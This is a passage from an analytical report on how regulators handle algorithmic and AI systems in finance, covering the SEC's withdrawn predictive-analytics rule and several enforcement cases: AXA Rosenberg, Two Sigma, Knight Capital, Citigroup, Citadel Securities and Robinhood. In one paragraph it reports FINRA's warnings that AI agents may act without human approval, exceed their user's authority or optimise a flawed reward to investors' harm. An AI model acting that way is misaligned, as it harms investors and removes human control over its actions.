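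The SEC's better argument is that these models can be opaque. If a firm trained its model on past sales by staff who earned bonuses for selling the firm's own funds, the model would learn to favour those funds even though nobody put revenue into the formula. Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to have procedures for identifying conflicts behind its recommendations, but it does not prescribe a test that would find this one. However, the SEC offered little evidence that this was already happening, and it described most of the harms as things that firms "may" or "could" do.

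The gap has little to do with AI, a point neither side dwelt on. In the Ontario experiment, people were steered by a fixed list of popular shares, which needs no learned model. Regulation Best Interest does not cover such a list because its drafters assumed that brokers influence customers by advising them. The SEC could have fixed that with another technology-neutral rule, extending the regulation to any feature that a broker designs to increase trading. It would still have had to decide which features count, but the rule would not have covered a calculation in an adviser's office.

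### The withdrawal

Control of the SEC changed after the 2024 election. On 12 June 2025 the agency withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. The SEC's notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), gave no reasons specific to this rule. It stated only that the SEC did not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal if it later decided to act. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers* links the decision to Atkins's testimony to Congress nine days earlier, when he promised to consider how rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build up.

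The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, welcomed the withdrawal. In 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, the association criticised the predictive analytics proposal as broad and prescriptive. The description was fair, but the SEC dropped the narrow part of the proposal along with the rest.

### What stands in its place

FINRA issued Notice 24-09 in June 2024, while the proposal was still pending. In it, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, whether the firm built the system or bought it. A firm's supervisory procedures should address the accuracy of the model, the integrity of its data and customers' privacy. The notice created no new duties and did not change the meaning of "recommendation".

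FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that an AI agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user meant to give it, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached a result. It also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to optimise for something that harms investors, which is close to what the SEC had feared. FINRA suggests that firms track what their agents do and decide where a person must approve an action, but ignoring these suggestions does not in itself break a rule.

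Most of the SEC's recent statements have come from Brian Daly, the director of its Division of Investment Management. In December 2025 he said he preferred targeted actions and staff engagement to rulemaking, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda*. The following month, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026), he approved of advisers using AI to help them vote their clients' shares, but added that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment.

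In a speech on 3 February 2026, Daly said that fear of liability was slowing the adoption of AI, though he thought the difficulties "should not be insurmountable" (Orrick, *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications*, 2026). He also acknowledged that several basic questions remained open, including whether an AI tool might count as marketing or as investment advice, and whether it might need to be registered (Vigilant, *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management*, 2026).

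By October he was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) from The Professions Cloud, a site that reviews AI tools. Together with the February speech, this advice puts the risk on the firm. An adviser that launches a chatbot must now decide for itself whether the chatbot gives investment advice, and may learn several years later that the SEC disagrees. Brokers learned in much the same way, through fines, what the record-keeping rules required of email.

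In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to Atkins seeking clearer answers about AI agents that trade on retail brokerage platforms. They said the practice raises serious questions about brokers' responsibilities and the accountability of AI developers (Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). The SEC scheduled a roundtable for 9 November on "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026) described an agenda covering how market participants use the technology, its risks and costs, and how the SEC could support its use.

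SEC examiners are asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026). They are likely to find weaknesses, since Shaw (2026) reported in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on human oversight. But a firm with well-trained staff could still run a notification model that favours options trading.

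### Cases over false claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled charges that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had made false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it fed their spending and social media data into an algorithm that picked investments. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not built the algorithm, but kept making the claim. Global Predictions had advertised itself as the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not substantiate its claims. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

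The SEC continued this kind of enforcement after its leadership changed. In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand. Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, suggested that a new SEC post covering AI and examinations could lead to more enforcement of the Marketing Rule, which governs advisers' advertising. Both Delphia and Global Predictions had violated that rule.

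The Delphia and Nate cases show that a general ban on false statements works well against lies about AI. They don't show how the law would treat an AI system that harmed customers, because Delphia's algorithm did not exist and, according to the SEC, people made Nate's purchases. A firm that truthfully advertised a model trained to maximise the firm's revenue would not be liable on the grounds used in these cases.

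### The four tests

The SEC regulates brokers whether or not they use AI, but the relevant duty applies only to recommendations, so it does not cover much of what a broker's app does to influence customers. The SEC's authority is also uncertain when a customer's own AI agent places the trades, because the agent's developer may be neither a broker nor an adviser.

A firm that steers a customer towards trades that suit the firm, without making a recommendation, commits a breach only if its message was misleading or otherwise unfair. The proposal would have made such steering a breach whenever it put the firm's interest ahead of the customer's.

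The withdrawal probably did the most harm by leaving violations hard to prove. Brokers already have to keep the messages they send, so an examiner can read the notification about the chipmaker. But she can't tell from it why the model chose that message, or how many more options customers bought because of the revenue weighting. The records required by the proposed rule would have shown both. The SEC could have required those records without banning any conflict of interest, and examiners could then have used them to enforce existing technology-neutral duties.

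The sanctions for false claims were small, totaling $400,000 for Delphia and Global Predictions. SEC enforcement has also been shrinking. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief for the year to September 2026, though the SEC's leaders do not accept these figures as a measure of success. The size of the penalty hardly matters for the broker in the example unless the SEC can first persuade a court that the notification was a recommendation.

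## Software failures at AXA Rosenberg, Two Sigma and Knight Capital

The SEC's withdrawn proposal was about software that did what its owner wanted. Firms also cause losses with software that does something nobody intended. When an investment manager's model went wrong, the SEC relied on the general duties in the Investment Advisers Act. But regulators in the United States and Europe wrote specific rules for orders sent to an exchange, starting with the SEC's market access rule of 2010.

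### A scaling error at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions using a quantitative model that chose shares largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes the model's three parts. The Alpha Model rated companies on their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated the risk specific to each share and "common factor" risks, such as exposure to a single industry or country. The Optimizer weighed the ratings against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

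In April 2007 AXA Rosenberg introduced a new Risk Model, which sent some figures to the Optimizer as percentages and others as decimals. The two programmers who linked the programs failed to convert the figures to the same scale. Suppose a portfolio has 3% share-specific risk, which arrives as 3, and 5% industry risk, which arrives as 0.05. If the two risks are independent, the total is √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8%. The Optimizer would calculate √(3² + 0.05²), or 3.0%, so a heavy bet on oil companies would appear to add almost no risk.

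The firm's simulations before the release missed the error, and nobody independent checked the programmers' work. An employee found the error in June 2009 while comparing the model with its planned successor, and proposed fixing it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew to keep quiet and wait for the new version, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011).

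Clients were already complaining that their portfolios were performing badly and too exposed to certain industries. In July the firm blamed market volatility. In August it told a client that the disabled risk controls were working. It corrected the error in its US portfolios in September and in the rest by early November. The group's chief executive heard about the error only in late November, from an employee. The firm disclosed the error to the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and to clients two weeks later.

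A consulting firm estimated each account's extra exposure month by month and the resulting loss. It put the total at about $217 million across 608 of AXA Rosenberg's 1,421 portfolios, an average of $357,000 each. AXA Rosenberg repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty. Barr Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and agreed to be barred from the industry. The firm later paid another $65 million to settle a lawsuit by investors, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).

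### Why carelessness was enough

The SEC could charge the AXA Rosenberg companies without proving that they meant to harm anyone. It charged the parent company under two provisions of the Securities Act of 1933 on misleading statements and deceptive practices in the sale of securities. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that negligence is enough to violate these provisions. The SEC charged the two advisory companies under section 206(2) of the Advisers Act, which it later used against the robo-advisers, and found that they breached their fiduciary duty by concealing the error and delaying the repair. It added a charge against Rosenberg personally under section 206(1), which requires intent.

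The SEC also used the compliance rule, which requires an adviser to have written procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act. Inadequate procedures alone violate this rule. The company that built the model had told clients that it assessed common factor risks, but had no reasonable procedure to ensure that it did. The SEC treated writing the code as a serious risk in itself, which a compliance programme had to address.

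The case went further than the later robo-adviser cases because part of the violation was poor testing. But the SEC found the procedures inadequate because they didn't ensure that the model performed as the firm had represented, so a firm that promised less would have had less to test.

Pittman (2017), in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, argued that many in the industry read the case as making advisers strictly liable for programming errors, however careful they had been. He saw models as a form of research and mistakes in building them as inevitable. He argued that an adviser who relies on a faulty model should face the same standard of care as one who relies on a faulty analyst's report. Pittman's former law firm had represented AXA Rosenberg, but his point about equal treatment is sound. The strict-liability reading is harder to support, because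 the SEC relied on months of concealment and the absence of any independent check, and did not find that the original error was itself a breach of duty.

His comparison with research also overlooks a difference in scale. An error in an analyst's report usually affects one company's shares, and a portfolio manager may disagree with the report. The scaling error distorted hundreds of portfolios for more than two years without needing anyone's agreement.

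### Known weaknesses at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, invests using many models that forecast returns from data. By March 2019 its employees had recognised that too many people could alter stored settings that controlled live models, but the firm did not fix this until August 2023. In the meantime one of its modellers, Jian Wu, made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. As a result, some funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and other funds and accounts earned $165 million less.

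In January 2025 the SEC settled with Two Sigma's two advisory companies. They had repaid the $165 million, and each paid a $45 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. An SEC official, quoted in InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*, said that advisers must fix material weaknesses promptly and that "doing nothing for years is not the answer". Two Sigma said it had reported the problem itself in 2023 and compensated clients promptly.

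Prosecutors charged Wu in September 2025 with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) recounts the allegation that, after the firm discovered what he had done, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

| | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Time between staff recognising the problem and its repair | 3 to 4 months | about 4 years and 5 months |
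| Clients' losses, repaid | $217 million | $165 million |
| SEC penalty on the firm | $25 million | $90 million |
| Penalty as a share of clients' losses | 12% | 55% |
| Main grounds | misleading clients, breach of fiduciary duty, weak procedures | breach of fiduciary duty, weak procedures, failure to supervise an employee |

Two Sigma was liable for leaving open a weakness that an employee exploited, whether or not it hid a known error from clients. The duty of care therefore covers who can change a model as well as how the firm builds it. This matters more as firms move from fixed formulas to learned models, where changing one stored number can alter thousands of trades without any change to the code.

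The general duty set no deadline for Two Sigma to restrict access to its models, and the SEC might never have raised the matter if Wu had left them alone. The penalties are also hard to predict from the conduct. Two Sigma paid a larger penalty than AXA Rosenberg, both in dollars and relative to clients' losses, even though Two Sigma reported its error and AXA Rosenberg hid its own. Part of the difference may come from a separate violation, in which Two Sigma made departing employees declare that they had not complained to a government agency.

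### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It followed fixed instructions and did not learn from data.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

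In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran the old function without its counter. If a customer ordered 300 shares, that server would buy 300, then another 300, and keep going.

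Knight's staff soon saw a huge position building in an account that had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders. They tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

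### What the market access rule required

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and firms had to comply with it in stages from July 2011. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including brokers that let customers trade under their identifiers.

| Requirement | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Controls that prevent orders beyond a preset capital limit | No link between firm-wide limits and the entry of orders. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades and sent no alerts. |
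| Controls that prevent erroneous or duplicate orders | No comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete document that omitted important trading desks |
| Regular review of whether the controls work | No review of what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| Annual certification by the chief executive | A certificate that "processes" existed, not that the controls complied |

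The SEC also faulted Knight for having no written procedure for installing code on the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The rule mentions neither, but the SEC derived both from the rule's general requirement of controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. Knight paid $12 million, which also covered short-selling violations, and hired an independent consultant. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* notes that this was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

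The rule had been in force for a year but did not prevent the failure. Before the deadline, Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls, mainly by listing the ones it already had, and concluded that it complied. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

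### Why regulators did not rely on general duties

The duties used against AXA Rosenberg would have been of little use against Knight, because Knight had not deceived anyone. Fiduciary duties protect a firm's clients, but a malfunctioning order router can harm anyone in the market. Knight itself lost the $460 million, not the customers who placed the 212 orders. Knight's orders gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones, but Knight owed those traders no duty of care.

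Speed also limits what legal duties can prevent. AXA Rosenberg could have limited its clients' losses by correcting the model on the day an employee found the error. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and a duty that courts and regulators enforce years later can't stop losses that fast. The SEC observed that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

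Brokers also had an incentive not to check orders. Before the rule, some let trading firms send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, because checks slowed the orders down. A broker that added checks voluntarily could have lost customers to one that did not.

The market access rule is also technology-neutral in scope, since it covers orders that a person types as well as those that a program generates. It differs in requiring particular safeguards before anything goes wrong. An examiner can check whether a capital limit blocks orders, and the firm is in breach if it doesn't, even if no money has been lost.

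### European rules and Citigroup's mistyped basket

The European Union has specific rules for algorithmic trading. Its Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. A more detailed technical standard, RTS 6, requires controls on each order's price, value and volume, and limits on the number of messages a firm sends, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Firms must also test their algorithms, be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and assess their own compliance every year.

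The definition covers any trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. It excludes programs that only suggest investments to a trader and routers that only choose the exchange. Knight's router would have been covered because it also split orders.

The United Kingdom kept these requirements after leaving the EU. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. According to the FCA, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which began selling it in portions. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several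 European indices had briefly dropped.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the largest financial firms, explains why the controls let so much through. It distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which a trader can. The order triggered 711 alerts, only 65 of them hard blocks. All the alerts appeared in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without scrolling down. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the equivalent desk in New York did.

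The people and systems that should have raised the alarm afterwards did not. One monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team responsible for a second system was on leave, and its replacements did not react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. This closely resembles what happened with Knight's 97 emails, and it suggests that an alert is a poor substitute for a control that stops the order.

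The PRA fined Citigroup £33.88 million and the FCA fined it £27.77 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Both regulators relied on general duties, such as acting with due skill, care and diligence, alongside their specific rules on algorithmic trading. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, described the PRA's case as its first enforcement action under those rules. The general duties would probably have been enough to fine the firm, since the PRA had repeatedly criticised its trading controls from 2018. The specific rules would have been more useful earlier, if supervisors had treated the missing hard block as a violation before anything went wrong.

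### Whether the controls prevent failures

The evidence on prevention is mixed, partly because blocked orders rarely become public. Citigroup's controls stopped more than half of the basket, and one additional limit would have stopped the rest. In the United States, Goldman Sachs mistakenly sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders in August 2013, a year after Knight, and the SEC fined it $7 million under the market access rule.

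The best recent survey is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many applied them at a server that blocked any order that broke a limit. But some firms tested their algorithms against too few market conditions, some had not defined what counted as a material change to an algorithm, and some compliance staff understood little about how the controls worked. The sample was small, and the FCA started from the firms' own assessments. The pattern is still plausible, because firms did best where the standard specifies a control and worse where it calls for judgment.

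The FCA gave each firm individual feedback. It asked two of them for attestations, formal confirmations that a firm has done what it promised, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, ran a similar exercise with national regulators in 2024, after a flash crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had the required controls, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA responded with non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026.

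ESMA's briefing applies rules written for fixed instructions to learned models. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. ESMA nevertheless expects firms to consider AI in their annual self-assessments. A firm must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt a firm to consider new tests. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. A firm that retrains a model every night would therefore have to decide each day whether the changes since its last test were material. ESMA sets no threshold for that decision, which makes the specific rule nearly as open-ended here as a general duty.

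### Guidance on model risk for American banks

American bank supervisors took a third approach, between a general duty and a binding list of controls. In April 2011, two months after the AXA Rosenberg order, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, meaning the risk of harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, document them, monitor their results and have people independent of the developers check them. AXA Rosenberg had lacked such an independent check, though as an investment adviser it would not have been subject to the guidance.

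The 2011 guidance did not mention AI, but banks applied it to learned models as those models became common. Although it was never binding, banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Examiners could ask to see a bank's model inventory and independent reviews.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it and withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, it sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements.

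The new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A large bank that scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model should manage that model under the guidance. If it gives the same task to an agent built on a language model, only its general duty to operate safely and soundly clearly applies. It may be sensible to exclude such systems while supervisors work out how to validate them, but for now the detailed guidance does not cover the systems that are hardest to check.

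### The four tests

The general provisions applied more widely than the specific rules, which bind only certain regulated firms. AXA Rosenberg's parent company was not registered with the SEC in any capacity, but the SEC could still charge it under the Securities Act, which applies to anyone who misleads investors in a sale of securities. ESMA holds investment firms fully responsible for the bought-in algorithms they use, so a developer who sells a faulty trading program but does not trade may face only a claim under its contract.

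A careful firm that promptly finds, repairs and discloses a coding error has probably not breached the general duties, and its clients may have to bear the loss. A missing capital limit, however, breaches the market access rule from the first day, even if the software never fails.

The cases differ most in how easily the failure could be proved. Knight's was visible to the whole market within minutes. AXA Rosenberg's clients could not see its error, only that their portfolios were too exposed to certain industries. The SEC learned of the error because employees spoke up inside the firm and an examination was about to start, and it later credited a former senior executive for substantial help with the investigation (SEC, 2012). Two Sigma reported itself. Nothing here suggests that the SEC would have found either problem unaided. A rule requiring an independent test and a saved copy of every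 model version would have given examiners something to look for. The SEC later imposed something similar on AXA Rosenberg by having a consultant review how it documented errors and kept old versions of its code.

Sanctions matter least when a firm bears the losses from its own errors. Knight's software failure cost it $460 million, and the $12 million penalty added less than 3% to that. No broker that understood the risk would have taken it to save the cost of a second technician. An investment manager can keep collecting fees while a hidden modelling error costs its clients money, so the size of the penalty matters much more for a firm like AXA Rosenberg, which paid $25 million for concealing an error that cost its clients $217 million.

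## Best execution at Citadel Securities and Robinhood

The controls that Knight lacked stop a broker from sending unintended orders, but they don't help a customer whose order goes through normally at a poor price. That customer relies on the duty of best execution, which is older than electronic trading. FINRA's version goes back to a 1968 interpretation. The SEC penalised Citadel Securities in 2017 and Robinhood in 2020 over how they handled retail orders with software. Both firms used fixed formulas rather than systems that learned.

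### What the duty requires

FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security, so that the customer gets the most favourable price possible in the market conditions at the time. FINRA judges diligence by the character of the market, the size and type of the trade, the number of markets the broker checked, the accessibility of the quotes and the terms of the order.

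A broker that routes orders automatically may carry out a "regular and rigorous" review, at least every quarter, for each security and type of order, instead of examining every order. The broker compares the prices it gets with those available from competing markets, and considers speed, the likelihood of execution and any payments it receives for its orders. If it finds material differences, it must change its routing or justify keeping it. It cannot pass the duty to another firm. FINRA's 2015 guidance requires firms to review each order they fill themselves, according to JD Supra's *FINRA Issues Guidance on Best Execution*.

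The SEC has no best execution rule of its own. It reads the general bans on fraud as requiring brokers to seek good terms, because a broker that accepts an order implies that it will seek them.

In the European Union, MiFID II requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result for clients, considering price, costs, speed, the likelihood of execution and settlement, and the size and nature of the order. For retail clients, the result mainly means the price plus all costs. The previous directive required only "all reasonable steps", and ESMA regards the new wording as a higher bar. Firms must be able to show their regulator, on request, that they have complied. Like the American duty, the European one doesn't guarantee the best price on every order.

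### How a retail order reaches the market

When a customer taps "buy" in a trading app, the broker's routing program usually sends the order to a wholesaler, a trading firm that specialises in retail orders. The main American wholesalers are Citadel Securities, Virtu, G1X and Jane Street. The wholesaler's algorithm then either sells the customer shares from the firm's own account, which is called internalising, or tries to buy them elsewhere and pass them on.

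Each exchange publishes its highest bid to buy and lowest offer to sell. The national best bid and offer is the highest bid and the lowest offer on any exchange. At the time of both cases, the official calculation counted only quotes for "round lots", usually of 100 shares, so an offer of 40 shares at a better price did not affect it.

A wholesaler earns money by buying near the bid and selling near the offer. To attract orders, it can share part of the gap between the two with the customer by beating the official quote, which is called price improvement. It can also pay the broker, which is called payment for order flow. This creates a conflict of interest, because money that goes to the broker could have gone to the customer. American rules allow the payments if the broker discloses them and doesn't let them interfere with best execution. The EU now bans brokers from accepting them for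 retail orders, and the last national exemptions ended on 30 June 2026.

Suppose the official best offer for a share is $10.02. Two customers of different brokers each buy 1,000 shares at the same moment, one at $10.012 and the other at $10.019. Both prices beat the official offer, so both apps can truthfully report price improvement, of $8 and $1. The second customer paid $7 more, but she can't tell because she sees only her own price. Over a million such orders, her broker's customers would pay an extra $7 million. If the wholesaler passed $3 of each $7 to the broker, the broker would earn $3 million by getting its customers worse prices.

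### Citadel Securities and its two algorithms

From late 2007 to January 2010, Citadel Securities used two sources of prices. The official feed combined quotes from all the exchanges. The direct feeds, which the firm bought from some exchanges, were often a few milliseconds ahead and included small quotes that the official feed left out. Two algorithms acted when the two sources showed different prices, according to the SEC's order (2017).

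FastFill acted when a direct feed showed a better price than the official one. If the official offer was $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.00, FastFill sold the customer shares at $10.01, often with a discount too small to make up the difference. SmartProvide acted when the official price was better. If the official offer was $10.01 and a direct feed showed $10.02, it could post an order to buy at $10.00 and wait up to a limit of one to five seconds. About 18% of the shares it handled were probably bought at least a penny more cheaply this way. Some of the other orders got a worse price than an immediate trade would have given them.

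Even FastFill's effects were mixed. The algorithm filled a whole order at one price, however few shares the market was showing at that price. This helped many larger orders, but many smaller ones did worse. The two algorithms handled about 0.6% of the unit's orders between June 2008 and January 2010. This small share is unsurprising because the feeds rarely disagreed. An industry study quoted by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) found that for most stocks the feeds matched for all but 23 seconds of the trading day.

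The SEC charged Citadel Securities only with making misleading statements under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence. The firm had told some of the brokers that sent it orders that a market order would trade at the best price "currently available in the marketplace", but its algorithms did not seek the best price the firm could see. The SEC did not find that the firm had breached its duty of best execution, so a more accurate description would have removed the basis for the charge.

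Citadel Securities paid $22.67 million without admitting or denying the findings. This consisted of $5.2 million in surrendered gains, almost $1.5 million in interest and a $16 million penalty. The order came seven years after the conduct ended.

### Robinhood and the 20/80 split

Robinhood charged its customers no commission and earned most of its revenue from payment for order flow. In 2016 it negotiated directly with wholesalers, some of which warned it that higher payments would leave less money for price improvement. One said that large retail brokers typically took a fifth of the combined value as payment and left four-fifths to customers as price improvement. Robinhood agreed to take about four-fifths and leave a fifth to customers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020).

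In 2017 Robinhood built a "smart order router", which sent each order to the wholesaler that had provided the most price improvement in that stock over the previous 30 days. The formula was sensible, and nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that it malfunctioned. But it chose only among wholesalers that had accepted Robinhood's terms. When one refused to keep paying the high rate, Robinhood stopped sending it orders. The router therefore selected the best of a set of poor prices, and an examiner who read only its code would not have found the problem.

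A committee at Robinhood met at least monthly to monitor execution and saw that customers were getting little price improvement, but it did not compare the results with those of other brokers until October 2018. A fuller internal analysis in March 2019 found Robinhood behind its rivals "no matter how we cut the data". The average order of more than 500 shares lost over $15 compared with rival brokers, more than the $5 commission those brokers typically charged. Robinhood's website claimed until June 2019 that its execution matched or beat that of other major brokers.

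Most of the SEC's case concerned this claim and Robinhood's failure to mention payment for order flow when it explained how it made money. But the SEC also found that Robinhood had violated its duty of best execution by not conducting adequate reviews from October 2016 to June 2019. The SEC had no best execution rule of its own, so it brought that finding under the Securities Act's antifraud provisions. FINRA had already fined Robinhood $1.25 million in December 2019 under its Rule 5310. The SEC's penalty was $65 million, and Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

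The SEC estimated that some orders lost about $34.1 million in price improvement, after subtracting the commissions customers had saved. It did not have to decide what price any particular order should have received, because the breach was the failure to compare execution quality. That is much easier to establish than bad advice was in the robo-adviser cases.

### Identical orders at six accounts

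A field test measured how much results differ among brokers that owe the same duty. For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (2025), Schwarz, Barber and colleagues opened six accounts at five brokers and placed about 85,000 market orders, worth $16 million, between December 2021 and June 2022. They sent orders for the same shares to several brokers at nearly the same time, in random sequence, and sold the shares about half an hour later. Most orders were for about $100, and orders of up to $5,000 gave similar results.

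| Account | Payment to broker, cents per share | Price improvement, share of the bid-offer gap | Cost of buying and selling $10,000 of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 0.099 | 47.2% | $7 |
| E*Trade | 0.180 | 36.1% | $20 |
| Fidelity | none | 35.8% | $23 |
| Robinhood | 0.215 | 26.8% | $31 |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | amount unknown | 19.5% | $44 |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | none | 18.8% | $46 |

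The costs exclude commissions, which applied only to the Interactive Brokers Pro account. A customer who bought at the official offer and sold at the official bid would have paid $62.

Payment for order flow doesn't explain the ranking. Fidelity and Interactive Brokers Pro both took none and got very different prices, while TD Ameritrade took payments and did best. The payments were also far smaller than the differences in price improvement between brokers. Schwarz and colleagues found that the same wholesaler gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. This may be partly because some brokers' customers cost more to trade with, as they are better informed or tend to buy the same shares at once, though the evidence is only suggestive.

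These results don't clear Robinhood, whose earlier deal openly gave up price improvement for payments. But they suggest that banning the payments would not by itself bring brokers' prices into line.

The duty of best execution doesn't make prices equal across brokers either, because it requires each broker to seek the best terms reasonably available to it, and a wholesaler might offer different brokers different terms. A broker also can't easily see what others get. Public reports on wholesalers averaged their prices across all brokers and left out small orders. InvestmentNews' *Free trading costs retail investors $34 billion a year, study says* reported an estimate of what investors would save by using the best of the five brokers instead of the fourth best. The estimate extrapolates to the whole market from a test made mostly of $100 orders, so it is better read as a sign that the stakes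 are large than as a measurement.

The follow-up, *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024), gives more direct evidence on whether brokers comply. It extended the test to about 150,000 trades and compared wholesalers within each broker. The gap between the most and least expensive wholesalers ranged from 42% to 151% of a broker's average cost and persisted over time. Yet four of the six brokers hardly changed their routing in response, and they sent more orders to the higher-cost wholesalers. Sending every order to the previous month's cheapest wholesaler would have cut costs by 34% on average.

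That sounds like a plain failure to "modify or justify", but the brokers may be choosing wholesalers for their performance on larger orders, which the test barely covered. Another study, using data that three brokers volunteered, found that brokers do respond to execution quality. Robinhood was the most responsive broker in the sample, so its routing had apparently improved since 2019, but its customers still got worse prices than customers of three rivals.

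### The rules in 2026

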